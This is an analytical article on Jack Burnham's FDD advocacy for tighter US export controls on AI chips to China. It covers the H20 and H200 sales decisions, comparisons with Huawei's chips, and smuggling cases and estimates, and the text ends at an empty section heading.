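# Jack Burnham on AI Chip Export Controls and Chip Smuggling to China

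## Who Jack Burnham is and which rules the work concerns

Jack Burnham is a senior research analyst in the China Program of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. Burnham writes mainly about China's armed forces and the technology they draw on, and has argued since at least January 2025 that the United States should sell China fewer artificial intelligence (AI) chips and less of the equipment to make them. The wider dispute is about export controls, which forbid firms to send certain goods or technology abroad, or to certain buyers, without a government licence. The US government first applied such rules broadly to AI chips bound for China in October 2022. Since then it has tightened some rules, relaxed others, and prosecuted people it accuses of smuggling the restricted chips.

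### Burnham and FDD

Burnham worked on defence policy before turning to semiconductors. FDD's staff biography, *Jack Burnham*, lists an honours degree in political studies from Queen's University and a master's in public policy from McGill University, both in Canada. After the first degree, Burnham worked at the NATO Association of Canada and then at the University of Alberta's China Institute, where Burnham wrote and led war games for senior officials and executives. While Burnham was at McGill, the Canadian magazine *Policy Options* listed Canadian foreign policy and international security as Burnham's interests. The University of Alberta's *Jack Burnham* profile lists defence policy, great-power competition and American policy in the Indo-Pacific. Neither degree is technical, and the FDD biography mentions no job in the chip industry or at an export-control agency, which is relevant when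 Burnham makes claims about what a particular chip can do.

FDD's publications page for Burnham, also titled *Jack Burnham*, lists 18 pieces under Burnham's name between 3 April and 15 May 2026, only four of which concern semiconductors. The rest cover subjects such as drones, Taiwan's arms purchases and Chinese support for Iran. Entries from the previous winter on FDD's *Jack Burnham* page cover Chinese military drills around Taiwan and, in several pieces, research security, meaning the risk that American research money or computing facilities help China's weapons programmes.

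Most of these pieces are policy briefs of a page or two. Burnham explains a recent news event, connects it to Chinese military power and closes with recommendations for Congress or the administration. The chip briefs go back at least to 14 January 2025, the day after the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for buying AI chips. In that brief, FDD's *‘Safeguard the Most Advanced AI Technology’* (2025), which is under 600 words long, Burnham summarised the rule and urged the incoming Trump administration to finalise it and go further, with steps such as screening American investment abroad and restricting the materials and software used in chipmaking. Besides these restrictions, Burnham wanted Congress to invest in the electrical grid so that data centres could be built faster in the United States.

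Besides the briefs, Burnham has written opinion articles for outlets such as The National Interest and the security site CyberScoop, and has filed formal comments with regulators. In April 2026, for instance, Burnham and retired rear admiral Mark Montgomery filed a comment on a proposed ban on certain semiconductors in federal purchasing.

Burnham works from press reports, indictments and government announcements rather than original measurement, and says so in the briefs. A brief of 29 April 2026 on chipmaking starts from a Reuters story of the day before, and in a brief of 20 March, Burnham (2026) wrote that the enforcement agency had "reportedly" suffered staff shortages. The facts are therefore as reliable as the reporting behind them. Burnham adds an interpretation of those facts and recommends what to do, and the interpretation sometimes goes further than the evidence. On 2 June, discussing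 American chips that Chinese firms had obtained unlawfully, Burnham (2026) called the scale of the breach "likely significant" while asking Congress, in the same sentence, to investigate how large it was.

FDD describes itself as a nonpartisan research institute focusing on national security and foreign policy. Journalists more often call it hawkish, largely because of its long campaign against the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Burnham's position on chips is in line with the institute's. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that shares the think tank's name, publicised a coalition letter in June urging congressional leaders to pass AI export controls, on the ground that America's lead over China is "real but fragile". Burnham's briefs are best read as advocacy for one side of an ongoing policy dispute. This doesn't make them wrong, but they rarely present the strongest case for selling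 chips.

### Why chips matter and how the law reaches them

Training a large AI model requires a vast number of simple calculations, most of which can run in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, are good at this, and developers connect thousands of them into clusters. A cluster's speed depends on the speed of each chip, the memory that feeds it (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, in the best chips) and the links that carry data between chips. American regulators have set limits on all three at different times.

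Much of the policy argument depends on whether China can make its own AI chips. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that favoured controls, Feith (2026) said Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. The difference in volume is larger. Feith cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The 2027 figure is based partly on companies' published plans, and all of these figures compare hardware and do not directly measure how good each country's AI models are.

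Governments can also restrict the tools used to design and make chips, since a country that cannot buy a chip may still try to buy these tools. Chip designers need specialised software. Foundries, which are factories that make chips for other firms, need chipmaking equipment that comes mainly from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. Other machines package the finished processor together with its memory.

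The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes export controls, decides on licences and pursues violations. The mission statement at the foot of its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) lists national security alongside "foreign policy, and economic objectives". These aims can conflict when the product is as profitable as an AI chip.

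To determine whether it needs a licence, an exporter generally checks its product against the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods with both civilian and military uses, and then looks at the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If these factors in combination require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a published policy of presumed approval, presumed denial or case-by-case review.

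A licence requirement still allows exports that BIS approves, although press coverage often treats it as a ban. In October 2023 BIS clarified that it can approve a licence even under a presumption of denial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS reportedly licensed over $100 billion in exports to Huawei and SMIC, China's leading foundry, between November 2020 and April 2021, while both were under restrictions. Because BIS has this discretion, an administration can allow or stop trade in a given chip without going to Congress.

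Other controls apply to specific buyers. The Entity List names foreign companies and people whom the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled items, sometimes including items that would otherwise not need one. Companies can get around a listing by reorganising. The Congressional Research Service reported in September 2025 that a listing covered only the named parts of a firm, and that BIS was still preparing to extend listings to majority-owned subsidiaries. Huawei, for example, sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to buying American technology, reportedly with some of Huawei's research teams on its staff.

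How a listing is drafted also matters. When Commerce listed Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, in November 2026, the export-control analyst Chris McGuire objected that the step "has ZERO effect!" because the department had omitted the key provision, according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026). Burnham (2026) made a different complaint in a brief of 16 July, criticising Commerce for reportedly refusing to blacklist dozens of Chinese technology firms.

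American export controls also cover some chips made abroad, which matters because most advanced chips are made in Asia. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims control over a foreign-made item if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. For example, since BIS expanded the rule in 2020, a Taiwanese foundry that uses American machines to make a processor for Huawei has needed an American licence to deliver it, even if the chip never enters the United States. Almost every advanced production line contains some American equipment, so the rule applies very widely.

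Companies can evade the rule. Huawei got its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, by having other design firms place the orders, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rule also strains relations with allies because it restricts whom their companies may supply. When BIS extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in 2024, it exempted countries whose own policies were in line with Washington's.

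### The controls since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS extended its restrictions from particular Chinese companies to the whole country. The new rules required licences for advanced AI chips, the equipment to make them, and a range of items for supercomputers. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its best AI products. The limit depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, with a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were similar to the controlled chips but had links of 400 gigabytes per second or less, and sold them to China legally. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

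The October 2023 update targeted that workaround. BIS now assessed chips by total processing performance (roughly, operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved) and by performance density, which is that total divided by the chip's area, so designers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the links. The update brought the A800 and H800 under control. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warning Nvidia about any further redesign for AI: "I'm going to control it the very next day." In November 2023, Nvidia announced the H20, a weakened H100.

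The 2023 rules also required a licence for certain exports to anywhere in the world if the customer, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in China. Chinese buyers had meanwhile been stockpiling. Direct American exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, but these figures exclude shipments through third countries.

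On 2 December 2024, the Biden administration issued two rules on memory and tools. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) reports that they added 140 companies to the Entity List and extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule. BIS put country-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging equipment, and gave exporters a set of "red flags" that require them to examine a customer more closely.

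The strategy behind all three rounds involved a compromise. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* identifies the aims as keeping advanced AI chips from China, preventing China from getting or making substitutes, and limiting the harm to American companies by letting them keep selling less advanced products. Much of the later dispute, including Burnham's part in it, is about which products should count as less advanced.

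In the account of The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), the hawks mostly had the upper hand until January 2025, with both parties in Congress applauding each new layer of rules. The course since then has been much less steady:

- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce it.
- March 2025: BIS adds 42 Chinese entities to the Entity List, and another 23 follow in September.
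- May 2025: BIS tells design-software firms that they need licences to sell to China, then drops the requirement in July after Beijing agrees to resume licensing rare-earth magnets.
- July 2025: Nvidia announces that it will resume H20 sales after an April ban, the subject of FDD's *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025).
- December 2025: President Trump announces sales of the much stronger H200, and licensing in January 2026 reopens the route, a change that left "mixed signals" about American aims in the view of the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).
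- April 2026: Commerce sends letters to several American chipmaking firms imposing new restrictions aimed at China's advanced chip sector.
- November 2026: BIS requires licences for chips in overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as the law firm's alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.
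- December 2026: senators question Jensen Huang of Nvidia about how many of the company's chips may have reached China, a hearing that McGuire discusses in McGuire (2026), *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

Burnham wants Congress to restrict sales and to limit Chinese firms' access to American AI chips anywhere in the world. To enforce the rules, Burnham would give BIS more resources and put stronger legal duties on sellers to check their customers. Burnham and Lazarow (2025) urged Washington to work with Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands on common export rules. By July 2026, Burnham was also asking Congress to tighten controls on Japanese and Dutch equipment that relies on American technology.

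## Burnham's case against selling H20 and H200 chips to China

### The decisions and Burnham's responses

The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump at the White House. Nvidia still needed export licences, but the administration said it would grant them automatically. In the FDD brief of 16 July 2025, Burnham and an FDD intern, Miles Kershner, called the reversal a mistake that would help Chinese AI firms immediately and give them time to reduce their dependence on imports. The administration then required 15 percent of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China in return. Burnham objected, in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *How Trump’s China Chips Gambit Could Backfire*, that the H20 was "the exact type of chip that is used for inference", which means running a trained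 model to answer users. A White House spokesman told the same outlet that Chinese competitors to the H20 were already available.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 as well, in return for a 25 percent share of the revenue. In FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), Burnham called this a "pay-to-play scheme" and "an even graver error" than the H20 decision, partly because of the precedent it set for later negotiations. Phillips-Robins (2025) shared the worry about precedent in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary that is otherwise much calmer than Burnham's brief. Washington had asked Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to accept economic harm to support the controls, and those governments could now ask why they should.

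Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing on 14 July 2026 that Chinese buyers had bought "a small quantity of chips". He added that BIS had refused some orders and that buyers had to accept inspections. Two days later, in FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), Burnham replied that even small sales would help the Chinese military. He also pointed out that Kessler had not described the security screening or said whether any inspection had taken place.

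Kessler was right about shipments. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported the same week that deliveries were negligible. But BIS had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, according to records a House committee released in November and EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Burnham's doubts about the screening also look better founded since Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relayed a report that Kessler had pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

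Larger deliveries came later in the year and then stopped. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes how Beijing let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent in August, approving imports case by case. Each company had to keep most of its American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ended 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping them and had included none in its forecast.

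Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The $2.4 billion cannot include most of these chips, since spread across all of them it would come to only $4,000 each.

Huang had resigned the week before Kress's announcement, amid allegations that a Chinese intelligence operation had targeted him. According to Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, Huang was back by the end of November, and members of both parties wanted tighter limits on sales. It is unclear whether Nvidia will resume shipments under Huang. AEI's *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026) treats this as the most important question for Chinese technology companies.

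### How far ahead the American chips are

Burnham starts from the premise that American chips outperform any that China can make in quantity. In December 2025, Burnham wrote that the H200 was "nearly six times as powerful" as the H20. A Hoover Institution commentary used about the same ratio. The table below gives Nvidia's published specifications and, for Huawei's newest chip, figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Processing speed is in trillions of operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

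| Chip | Processing speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

The H200's processing speed is 6.7 times the H20's, so Burnham's figure is if anything a little low, but its memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times as high. Processing speed matters most for training a model and for reading a user's prompt. Bandwidth matters most when the model writes its answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each new piece of text. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second and an H200 about 69 times. A company serving many users at once can share each read among them, which makes processing speed matter more, but the H200's advantage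 in writing answers is still far below sixfold.

Burnham doesn't separate training from inference. In 2025, Burnham argued against selling the H20 because of its strength in inference. The case against the H200 rests on a ratio that applies mainly to training, yet in July 2026 Burnham described the chip as a key input for "deploying" large models. By then Burnham was also making the comparison more loosely, calling the H200 "six times more powerful than other American chips allowed for sale" to China. That is wrong for AMD's MI325X, a chip in the same class that BIS opened to licensing at the same time as the H200.

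The July 2025 brief also contains a plainer error. Burnham and Kershner compared the H20's memory favorably with that of Nvidia's "previously export-compliant H100 line", but the H100 was never export-compliant for China, unlike the slowed-down H800. They were right about the memory, since the H20 has more of it than the H100 and reads it faster. The columnist Gordon Chang repeated and exaggerated the error in The Hill's *Selling US-made AI chips to China sacrifices America’s global standing*, where he called the H20 "significantly more powerful" than the H100. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed.

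Burnham's premise about Chinese chips is sound, though it is stronger on quantity than on quality. Phillips-Robins put the H200 only about 30 percent ahead of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, which is a smaller lead than Burnham's "far superior" suggests. Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027. The 910C, however, contained foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. For the Ascend 950, Huawei has to rely much more on SMIC, and it shrank the dies, probably so that fewer would be defective.

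Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for performance, Huawei's output equals about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and would reach only 6 percent at the extremes of the estimate. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, and with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimates 4 percent for 2026, using assumptions about Huawei's production that it calls very aggressive.

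The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters include corporations, thinks such comparisons miss how Huawei competes. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* points out that Huawei wires hundreds of weaker chips into one system, with 384 in its CloudMatrix compared with 72 in the competing Nvidia product. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei comes closest to Nvidia with these large systems. But they require more chips, which Huawei is short of.

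ITIF also claims that China has a surplus of computing capacity, with about a quarter of the world's total compared with 44 percent for the United States. IFP, the Institute for Progress, counted only AI supercomputers and found a fivefold American lead. Chinese companies behave as if they are short of capacity. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had to cut new sign-ups for its coding product to a fifth of their previous daily level. This also supports Burnham's view of the H20, because such firms lack the large volume of decent chips needed to serve users.

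### How computing power reaches the PLA

Burnham also argues that chips sold to Chinese companies end up strengthening the PLA. In July 2025, Burnham and Kershner wrote that PLA units had chosen not to buy Chinese-made chips because they performed worse, and that the military had bought chips designed by Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx. In December, Burnham added that the PLA had built DeepSeek's models into its military hospital systems and had shown off "robotic wolves" in an amphibious landing exercise. Burnham (2025) had already described non-combat uses of DeepSeek in a March brief, which the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party later cited in a letter to the Commerce Department.

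Hospital software is modest evidence of a military threat, but other researchers have found more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed three years of PLA procurement documents. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the military is adopting commercial language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others, and that many of these companies trained their models on American-designed chips. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that requested DeepSeek-based tools by name, but notes that this is a small number on a platform with about 25,000 notices a day. Even Castro (2026), who opposes broad controls, acknowledges in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* a report of hundreds of cases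 in which Chinese military bodies sought advanced Nvidia products.

The PLA can benefit from a chip sale by obtaining the chip or by using a model that a company trained on it. BIS's inspections address only the first route, because inspecting a data centre doesn't prevent a company from supplying its finished model to the armed forces. Phillips-Robins doubts that Washington can stop chips from changing hands inside China anyway. Burnham conflates the two routes, and in July 2026 he emphasised the one with less evidence, warning that each chip "may be used directly by the Chinese military". The list of buyers gives his warning some support, since BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies. A designation is evidence of ties to the military, but it doesn't show where a particular chip will go.

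It is harder to show that H200s would let the PLA do anything new. The American Security Project, a think tank, argues that they would not, because China's defence and intelligence services can already work with stockpiled American chips, domestic substitutes and clusters of older machines. Gregory Allen, who worked on AI weapons at the Pentagon, sides with Burnham. In an interview with Martin and Al-Waheidi (2026), *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, Allen warned that advanced American chips could threaten US military superiority. The procurement records show that the PLA wants these models and chips, but not how much worse it would fare without them.

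### Whether sales make China dependent

The administration mainly defends the sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", and to stay "one step ahead" of what China could build. This partly revives an older policy, which AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* calls "relative advantage" and says ended in 2022, when the Biden administration decided to seek as large a lead as possible.

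ITIF explains the mechanism behind the argument. Developers write software for Nvidia chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which has a broad set of libraries and tools. Huawei's chips use another platform, CANN. Moving from one to the other is slow and costly, so developers tend to stay with Nvidia, but if a ban forces them to switch, they may never return. A ban also gives Huawei more customers and more revenue to improve its products.

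Burnham responds that Beijing decides how long China depends on American chips. FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), which Burnham wrote with the intern Duncan Lazarow, describes an order of 5 November 2025 to state-funded data centres. The order barred projects less than 30 percent complete from acquiring foreign chips, and officials would decide case by case whether projects further along could keep theirs. Two months earlier, China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying Nvidia processors. Burnham and Lazarow traced the drive for self-sufficiency back to 2014, long before the chip controls. By July 2026 Burnham was calling H200 purchases "a reversible measure" that relieved strain on Chinese firms while the country finished its move to domestic chips.

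Events since then have counted against the addiction theory. In April 2026 DeepSeek released its V4 model, which it had optimised for Chinese chips, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba rushed to order Huawei's Ascend 950, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). A commentary for Just Security, an online forum on national security law, calls lasting dependence an illusion, partly because Huawei is working on ways to run CUDA software on other chips. ITIF could fairly reply that the controls caused the switch to Chinese chips. Capacity's article supports that reply, but it also reports that the same controls limit how many chips Huawei can deliver.

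The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are a problem for both Lutnick's plan and Burnham's account. Lutnick's plan cannot work if Beijing rations the chips, but a government that badly needed to buy time would presumably have let more of them in. A weaker version of Burnham's account still fits, in which Beijing admits just enough chips to relieve its largest companies (several got about 10,000 each) and keeps the rest of the market for Huawei. Phillips-Robins predicted something like this in December 2025, with foreign chips supplying what Chinese firms could not make.

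The rationing also makes ITIF's commercial argument less important. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, Castro (2026) warned in November that sweeping new restrictions would weaken American chip companies and benefit Chinese ones. Burnham had told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the market was large and growing without China. As long as Beijing turns most of the chips away, Nvidia would lose fewer sales to an American ban than Castro fears, though the ban would also keep fewer chips out of China than Burnham hopes.

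### DeepSeek as evidence for both sides

DeepSeek appears in most of Burnham's chip briefs, usually as proof that the controls work. The company has publicly blamed the controls for holding its models back, and Burnham describes Chinese firms making up for the shortage by splitting tasks across more chips and using more electricity. Burnham also says that China continues to get chips through smuggling and that legal sales now add to that supply. Two news reports about DeepSeek are consistent with the smuggling claim. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed an account of smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. A senior American official makes a similar allegation in Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026).

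Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite lesson. It argued that the controls may be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity pushes its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model made this plausible by reporting 2.788 million hours of chip time on H800s. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, a surprisingly low price for a leading model.

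CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* found some merit in the claim that the controls had failed but rejected the claim that large numbers of advanced chips are unnecessary. It recounts that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s by mid-2022, before the first controls. The H800 was legal until October 2023 and, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), matched the performance of the restricted H100. V3 is therefore evidence about badly drawn rules, and only weak evidence about how well tighter ones would work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, still named "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint.

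This favours Burnham's reading, but it is hard to disprove because he can attribute DeepSeek's struggles to the controls and its successes to smuggling. If a Chinese company trained a leading model entirely on Chinese chips, that would be clear evidence against his reading. V4 does not settle the matter, since a company can train a model on other chips and then adapt it to run on Huawei's.

### How many chips, and a tension in Burnham's own work

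Phillips-Robins argues that how many chips China gets matters far more than which model it can buy. According to the commentary, the Institute for Progress expected China to buy more than 2 million chips in a year if exports were unlimited. That would cut the American lead in installed AI computing power from more than 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. A couple of hundred thousand chips would leave the United States with a large advantage, and many of them would only replace chips that Chinese firms would otherwise have smuggled or rented abroad.

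The actual figures make this a serious objection to Burnham's claim that even limited sales are dangerous. An H200 has the processing speed of an H100, so the 879,000 chips BIS had approved by May 2026 would add at least roughly as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for the year. Burnham had good reason to object to licensing on that scale. But the deliveries Reuters described, around 10,000 chips to each of several companies, are a small fraction of the number approved. Nvidia alone is producing the equivalent of 23 million H100s a year, so these deliveries cannot do much to "close the computing gap with U.S. models", as Burnham put it in July.

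Burnham had come close to conceding this earlier. The brief of 10 December 2025 predicted that the H200 deal would "further enhance China's growing military". Thirteen days later, in the National Interest article *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength*, Burnham (2025) wrote that the deal would probably not have "a fundamental impact on China's computing power", and that China did not even want the chips. The damage he described in the opening paragraphs was mainly political: Washington was giving up a strong position because it feared a trade dispute, and China had emerged as a peer.

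The two statements are compatible if the PLA needs only a little computing power. Ten thousand H200s are negligible in a national total but could be a lot for one military programme. However, this defence holds only for chips that the PLA itself uses. It is better documented that the PLA benefits from commercial companies that train stronger models and pass them on. The deal would greatly increase that benefit only if it substantially eased those companies' chip shortage. Burnham doubted on 23 December that it would, and deliveries so far have supported his doubt.

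## Chip smuggling and the means to enforce the rules

### What counts as smuggling

Smuggling here means moving controlled chips into China without the licence that American law requires, usually by lying about who will receive them. The term excludes the H200s that BIS licensed for Chinese buyers. It also excludes chips that a Chinese company rents in a foreign data centre, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026. Some purchases by foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms are harder to classify. The subsidiaries may have bought advanced chips without licences before BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they needed licences, and Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that American officials disagreed about whether the rules had ever contained a loophole.

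Selling smuggled chips inside China breaks no Chinese law, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In 2024 journalists found dozens of vendors offering them on online marketplaces. American authorities therefore have to stop the chips before they reach China.

### The Super Micro case and three smaller ones

Burnham's main example is an indictment that the Justice Department unsealed on 19 March 2026. It charges three people connected to Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips: the co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They have not charged the company.

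According to prosecutors, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, though it lacked the capacity to store or use so many. The defendants routed shipments through Super Micro's Taiwan office to Southeast Asia, where brokers sent most of the machines on to China. In December 2025, Sun allegedly helped set out "dummy" servers for a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect machines that were already in China. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another person loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer so that they could put them on the dummies.

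AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Patel reports that the trial has moved from November to March 2027. Chang was a fugitive when Burnham wrote about the case in March. In August, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to hide illegal server exports to China. The nine reportedly include an Nvidia senior manager and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

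The $2.5 billion that Burnham treats as smuggled to China is the value of the servers sold to the Southeast Asian company. Epoch AI points out that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, all of it shipped in April and May 2025. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), which Burnham wrote the day after the indictment, understates this best-documented part, giving $150 million for the same two months, probably because two digits were swapped.

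The brief also mentions two earlier cases. In November 2025 prosecutors accused four people of running a Florida front company that received $4 million from Chinese firms to buy and export Nvidia chips. A month later they announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against an American-based network accused of exporting, or trying to export, $160 million worth of chips. A week after the Super Micro indictment, they charged three more people with conspiring to send chips to China through business contacts in Thailand.

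### How much of the trade the cases reveal

Burnham concludes from these cases that prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade, that the industry cannot police itself and that Washington spends too little on enforcement. The CyberScoop article *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* takes its title from the first claim, but Burnham does not estimate the total size of the trade in it.

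Researchers have produced three main estimates of chip smuggling to China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the 2024 volume by multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each might sell. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, extended their figure to 2025. Epoch AI combined this resale method with a second one based on indictments and press investigations. The second method discounts for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales up the result to account for undetected schemes. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the chips' processing speed.

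| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This supports Burnham's view that smuggling matters. By that estimate, smuggling was a much larger source of chips than the licensed H200 deliveries in summer 2026 appear to have been.

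The estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed the range for the number of vendors in 2024 and most of the range for their sales. The second method is more independent, but it depends on a guess about how much chip smuggling goes undetected, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25 percent of it, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, and bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

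Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 of these and Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, for 111,000, so nearly nine-tenths of this total comes from two cases, and the second is unproven. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is higher. Burnham is therefore probably right that much of the trade remains hidden, but the evidence doesn't establish that most of it is, as "tip of the iceberg" implies. If the true total is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, most of the trade is already public.

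Epoch AI also found that after Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025, smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion worth of chips into China in about three months, and that demand on the grey market seemed to fall when the administration lifted the ban. Burnham likewise writes in CyberScoop that people smuggle chips because "that's where the profit is". If so, the tighter sales limits that Burnham wants would increase the incentive to smuggle, and some chips sold legally would replace smuggled ones. Burnham could answer that China still gets the chips when they are sold legally, and that better enforcement would deal with the extra smuggling. But the case against legal sales would then depend on enforcement that Burnham considers inadequate.

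### Whether the industry can police itself

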